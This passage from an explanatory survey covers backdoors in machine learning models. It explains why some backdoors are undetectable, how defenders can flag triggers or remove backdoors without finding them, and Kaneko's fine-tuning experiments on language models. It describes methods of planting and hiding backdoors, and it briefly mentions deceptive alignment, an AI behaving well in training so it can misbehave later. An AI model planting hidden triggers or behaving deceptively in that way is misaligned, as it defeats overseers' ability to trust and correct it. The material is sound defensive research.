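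| Sparse secret | All weights | Pre-trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Gaussian first layer | The whole model | Deep networks with a frozen first layer | m is much smaller than n |

### The weaknesses announced in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so it is unclear whether any signature schemes are affected.

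Even if some signature schemes are broken, the theorem about signatures would still hold, because it requires only that one secure scheme exists. To refute that assumption, someone would have to show that one-way functions do not exist. A tester who could forge a broken scheme's signatures could activate a backdoor built on it, but an attacker could choose another scheme. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens one such option, HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

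The lattice assumptions also appear intact. Anthropic and OpenAI say the December findings do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, several of which use lattices. They also say the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

Those papers bear more directly on the random-features backdoor. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. But the proof for random features relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which the algorithm does not solve. Anthropic reported no better attacks on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and the review group says that some of the other findings strengthen the theory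 behind those systems.

If someone found an efficient algorithm for arbitrary lattices, the proof that the random-features backdoor is undetectable would no longer hold. The bound of Õ(√(m/n)) for networks with a Gaussian first layer would still hold, because it does not rely on a hardness assumption. But with such an algorithm, outsiders might also be able to find collisions, in which case the trainer would lose the advantage of knowing z.

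## Can a defender recognise the trigger, or remove it without finding it?

A defender can sometimes recognise the trigger, or remove it without finding it, even when no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The tests in the previous section examine only the model, but a company that uses a spam filter also sees the incoming messages and can try to detect whether each one is a trigger. It can also wrap the filter in a procedure that gives a sound answer whether or not there is a backdoor. If the attacker planted the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with enough triggered inputs can work out the rule that makes them triggers.

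### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes recognising a trigger as a game. The trigger here is one complete input, not a mark that works on many inputs. For a spam filter, the game goes as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of emails and an original filter f from a class H.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, an email drawn from D.
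3. The attacker chooses a backdoored filter f* from H. It must give x* the opposite label from f, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of emails.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random email, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the filter's full description and run it on any number of emails from D, but has no true labels. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1−δ against every attacker, including one who knows the method.

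The attacker does not choose the trigger, x*, and must choose f before seeing it. If the attacker saw the trigger first, the defender could lose even on a very simple class. Suppose each filter in H flags exactly one email, so that H has VC dimension 1. The attacker could let f flag x* and let f* flag some other random email. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a filter that flags one random email, together with a second, unrelated email, and could only guess which filter it had.

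With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d. It lies between

max(½, 1 − 15dε) and max(½, 1 − ½(d−1)ε).

The win rate a defender can guarantee therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. For the linear filter with d = 100, a defender can win at least 98.5% of the time if the two filters disagree on at most one email in 100,000. If they may disagree on just over 1% of emails, an attacker can choose a distribution on which no defender does better than random guessing.

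To reach 98.5%, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random emails with the suspect filter, here 20,000, learns a new filter from them, and checks whether the two filters agree on the email in question. In at least 80% of such samples, f and f* agree on every email. A filter learned from one of these samples therefore learns from the labels f would give, so it usually gives the trigger its original label and contradicts f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the email if most of the new filters disagree with the suspect one. About 1,400 repetitions bring the risk from unlucky samples below 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues adapted this vote from Hanneke and colleagues' defence against targeted poisoning, but here the labels come from the suspect filter itself.

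The upper limit comes from the same kind of distribution as the dη rate for targeted poisoning. Here it has one common email and 99 rare ones, each with probability ε. The attacker labels the rare emails at random and then flips the label of the trigger, so the defender has to guess whenever a rare email arrives.

A second method gives nearly the same bound without relearning. The defender draws one filter at random from the neighbourhood of the suspect filter, giving less weight to filters that disagree with the suspect more often, and checks the email against the drawn filter. The weights barely change when f* replaces f, for the same reason that poison barely changes the exponential weighting of Chornomaz and colleagues.

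### Defenders with limited computing time

The learning rule behind the 98.5% takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, and the rest of the proof still works if ε is below some inverse polynomial. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. Linear filters are one example, because linear programming quickly finds a filter that fits the labels.

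For richer classes, an efficient defence may not exist. Christiano and colleagues prove that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key K. A "punctured" version of the key computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input, and reveals no usable information about the output there.

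The original program f is an obfuscated copy of the function with the full key. The backdoored program f* is an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at x* and stores the opposite of the correct answer for x*. No efficient defender can tell the two apart. To see why, consider a third obfuscated program with the punctured key and the correct stored answer. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and without the full key either value of that bit looks equally plausible.

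The two programs disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ. The VC dimension of the class is polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. An efficient defender has neither that time nor the key K, which would let anyone compute the right answer at x* and spot the trigger at once.

### When defence is easier than learning

A defender can sometimes recognise a trigger without learning the function. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender of a tree with at most s leaves can count the number D of different bits the tree read on the way to its leaf, and reject the input if 2^(−D) ≤ δ/s.

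With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, this means rejecting any input whose path examines 17 or more different bits. Each leaf at the end of such a path receives at most one random input in 100,000, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so at most 1% of random inputs trigger a false alarm.

A trigger x* must reach a deep leaf of the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with x* in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most a fraction ε of the total. They make up at least 2^−(d + d′), where d and d′ are the depths of the leaves that x* reaches in the original and backdoored trees. Because x* was chosen at random, d is probably small, so d′ must be large to keep the fraction within ε. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in ten billion here.

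The test takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no samples. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn trees of polynomial size from uniformly random examples alone. Christiano and colleagues also construct an artificial class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. It consists of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function to choose.

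The tree test checks how the model reached its answer, and similar tests may be harder to design for other models. Thomas Read found a pair of Boolean formulas that disagree on only one input, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for rare patterns at the gates would find none. Rewriting the formula algebraically produces a part that switches on for only one input in 2^(n−1), but the defender would have to do this before testing.

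Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives part of the motive. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The analogy is weakest where the game draws the trigger at random, which is the step that makes the game winnable. In deceptive alignment, the system's architecture and training would determine the inputs on which it misbehaves, so the researchers hope for more tests like the one for trees and trust relearning less.

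### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

A 2022 proof showed that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads the weights, but a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) concludes that no statistical defence can overcome this undetectability unless the cryptographic assumption is false. That is right about detection but may not apply to removal.

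One approach treats a backdoor as a malicious choice. Many models have good average accuracy, and the attacker picks one that also misbehaves on selected inputs. A secure procedure must give answers that follow nearly the same distribution whichever accurate model it starts from, so the attacker's choice makes almost no difference. It should also need fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could replace the suspect one.

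Their global method produces a complete clean model. It works on inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the values, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three values is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose this is the true concept, each input has 1,000 values, and a supplier delivers a model that is wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs. Those errors can change any coefficient by at most 0.002, so the concept's four nonzero coefficients stay at least 0.498 in size and all others are at most 0.002. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large ones by querying the model, without checking all 2^1000 products. The defender then discards the model and estimates the four coefficients from fresh labelled examples. The supplier's model affects only the list of products, and every model this accurate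 gives the same list, so no backdoor can carry over to the defender's new model.

In general, the method requires every nonzero coefficient of the true concept to have a size of at least some τ. For yes-or-no labels, the suspect model may err on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, and the true labels may contain a little noise within the same limit. If the concept depends on ten of 1,000 values, τ can be as small as 1/512, and the limit is about one error in 38 million inputs. That is very demanding, but the suspect model can greatly reduce the computation by narrowing the search for the relevant values. Without it, a learner might have to search through some 10²³ possible sets of ten values, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can find sets of logarithmic size from random examples.

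### A linear example

The local methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues clean one answer at a time. They build on random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s that replaces a question about one chosen input with questions about random inputs.

Suppose a lender's model should give each applicant the risk score

h(x) = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂,

and applicants are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The supplier has altered the model so that everyone close to (0.5, 0) gets a score of 0 instead of about 12. An applicant at exactly that point applies.

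1. The defender draws a random point from the disc, say (0.1, 0.3), which is 0.5 away from the applicant.
2. On the line from the applicant through that point, the defender picks a second point, say (−0.3, 0.6), which is 1 away.
3. The model gives these points scores of 11 and 10. A straight line through the two scores reaches 12 at distance 0, which is the applicant's true score.
4. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median.

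The defender chooses the second point's distance r with probability density proportional to r^(n−1) in n dimensions, up to the edge of the region. This makes the second point, taken alone, as evenly spread as the first. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of all inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so most pairs contain no corrupted input. Averaging over inputs close to the applicant, as randomised smoothing does, would fail here because the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood.

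The method makes small errors larger. If the model's two scores were 11.1 and 9.9, the line would reach 12.3, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.3. Errors grow more in high dimensions, because random points in a ball are nearly all close to its surface, so the two points are at almost the same distance from the applicant. The theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, getting every score right to within 1 therefore requires the model to be within 0.00005 on at least 99% of inputs. However, the number of queries does not depend on the dimension, and the procedure itself needs no labelled examples.

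The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within that margin of 1. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use labelled examples to estimate and subtract the bias the attacker introduced. The answers are then right on average, and errors grow by about n^0.9 instead of n. A similar method handles polynomials of degree k by using k + 1 points on each line, but errors can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of order n raised to some multiple of k is unavoidable.

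### What the defender must know about the true labels

The global and local methods both need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a labelled sample. They also need the true labels to have a particular structure, which the defender usually has to assume without verifying. The global method assumes that the labels have large Fourier coefficients and that inputs are uniformly random. The local methods assume that the scores are close to a linear function or a polynomial and that inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region.

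Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the supplier were honest, the defender would in effect be learning the true concept with the help of someone who answers any question correctly. A 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman shows that when the data may follow any distribution, such help does not make learning substantially easier than learning from random examples.

The linear method does not fit the spam filter of earlier sections because the filter's yes-or-no labels jump from −1 to +1, which is not close to any linear function. More seriously, marked spam lies off the line that real mail occupies, so querying the model on real mail cannot show how it should score a marked message. The theorem covers any input the attacker chooses inside the region that the data fill, but not outside it. Christiano and colleagues' game has the same limit, since their trigger is drawn from D.

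### Installing a trigger by labels is learning it

Some triggers are rules that many inputs satisfy, such as a writing style or a combination of words. Blocking one triggered message does not help much if the attacker can write another, so the defender needs to know the rule. An attacker would like to keep it secret in the way a cryptographic key is.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this is impossible if the rule influences training only through labels. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels them with V to get a sample S, and runs a training procedure on S. The resulting model gives the attacker's chosen output on nearly all triggers and on few other inputs. Now define

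h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the attacker's output on x, and 0 otherwise.

This h predicts V on fresh inputs, and its error is at most the larger of the backdoor's two failure rates. The attacker has therefore run an efficient learning algorithm for V. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same distribution can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. So if the attacker draws the rule from a family that no efficient algorithm can learn, no efficient training procedure can install it from labels.

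A secret key does not change this. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender who sees the inputs can read the key. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same proof applies.

Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the sparse version, one secret position had a weight of 1 and the others had 0, so an input was a trigger if the number in that position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with a fixed sentence, and the defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger.

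The table shows their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Sparse rule, attacker | Sparse rule, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

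With only ten triggers, both sides were near chance on the sparse rule too, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the dense rule, the attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule. The Llama model gave the attacker's sentence on 30% of triggers but also on 30% of other inputs, so attack success rate alone would have been misleading here.

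Sixteen weights are far fewer than cryptography uses. The dense result shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on this kind of rule, but it doesn't show that every efficient algorithm would. The failure of ordinary fine-tuning is still the one that matters for an attacker who relies on someone else to do the fine-tuning.

The pattern also held for three published attacks on text models. The attacker and defender had average accuracies of 0.86 and 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a set of statistically chosen words.

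### Where would the defender get the triggers?

The proof assumes the defender has a labelled sample that includes triggered inputs. This assumption hardly matters when the trigger is a fixed string, since two or three triggered inputs would be enough to identify it. The defender may need thousands to identify a complicated rule, and a company that has never noticed an attack may have none.

A defender who has the model can label any input by running it, but must still find inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko tried this with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers, on rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With perfect labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to get the error down to 5%. With inputs suggested by Piccolo, the defender did equally well for one or two strings but needed roughly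 three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

The defender's sample and the inputs the attacker uses for training and for the attack must also all come from the same distribution. Clean-label attacks seem to break this condition, because their triggered training examples come from the target class and their triggered test inputs come from other classes. An attacker who trains with a stronger trigger than the one used later also seems to break it.

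The proof also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret. The choice of inputs could then carry information about the secret that an independent sample lacks. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic protection this way, but the theorem does not rule one out.

Even when every condition holds, copying the attacker's procedure can take a lot of compute. Kaneko had to do a fine-tuning run, but a defender facing a backdoor planted during pretraining might have to pretrain the model again.

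### Why undetectable backdoors remain possible

The three results give the attacker and the defender different powers.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Kaneko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | The model, the original function and the data distribution | The model | The labels and the distribution of training inputs |
| Triggered input comes from | Chance | The attacker | The attacker's distribution |
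| Defender gets | The full model and one input to judge | Answers to queries, and for some methods labelled examples | The full model and labelled triggers |
| Defender must | Say whether the input is a trigger | Give an answer that does not depend on the backdoor | Reconstruct the trigger rule |

Kaneko's theorem does not cover the ways in which attackers plant cryptographic backdoors. For the signature backdoor, the attacker must modify the model directly. For the random-features backdoor, and for the one that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in a network's first layer, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Christiano and colleagues' attacker writes the obfuscated program directly. If someone could compute the random numbers for a backdoor from a labelled sample of a hard-to-learn rule, then computing them and training with them would learn that rule efficiently, which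 contradicts the assumption that it is hard to learn.

The theorem also does not imply that a defender can detect every backdoor planted by poisoning. Kaneko's defender already has triggered inputs, so it knows that something is wrong. If poisoned data had taught a model to respond only to a trigger like the random password in the previous section, a company that had no triggered inputs and could only submit test inputs would almost certainly miss it.
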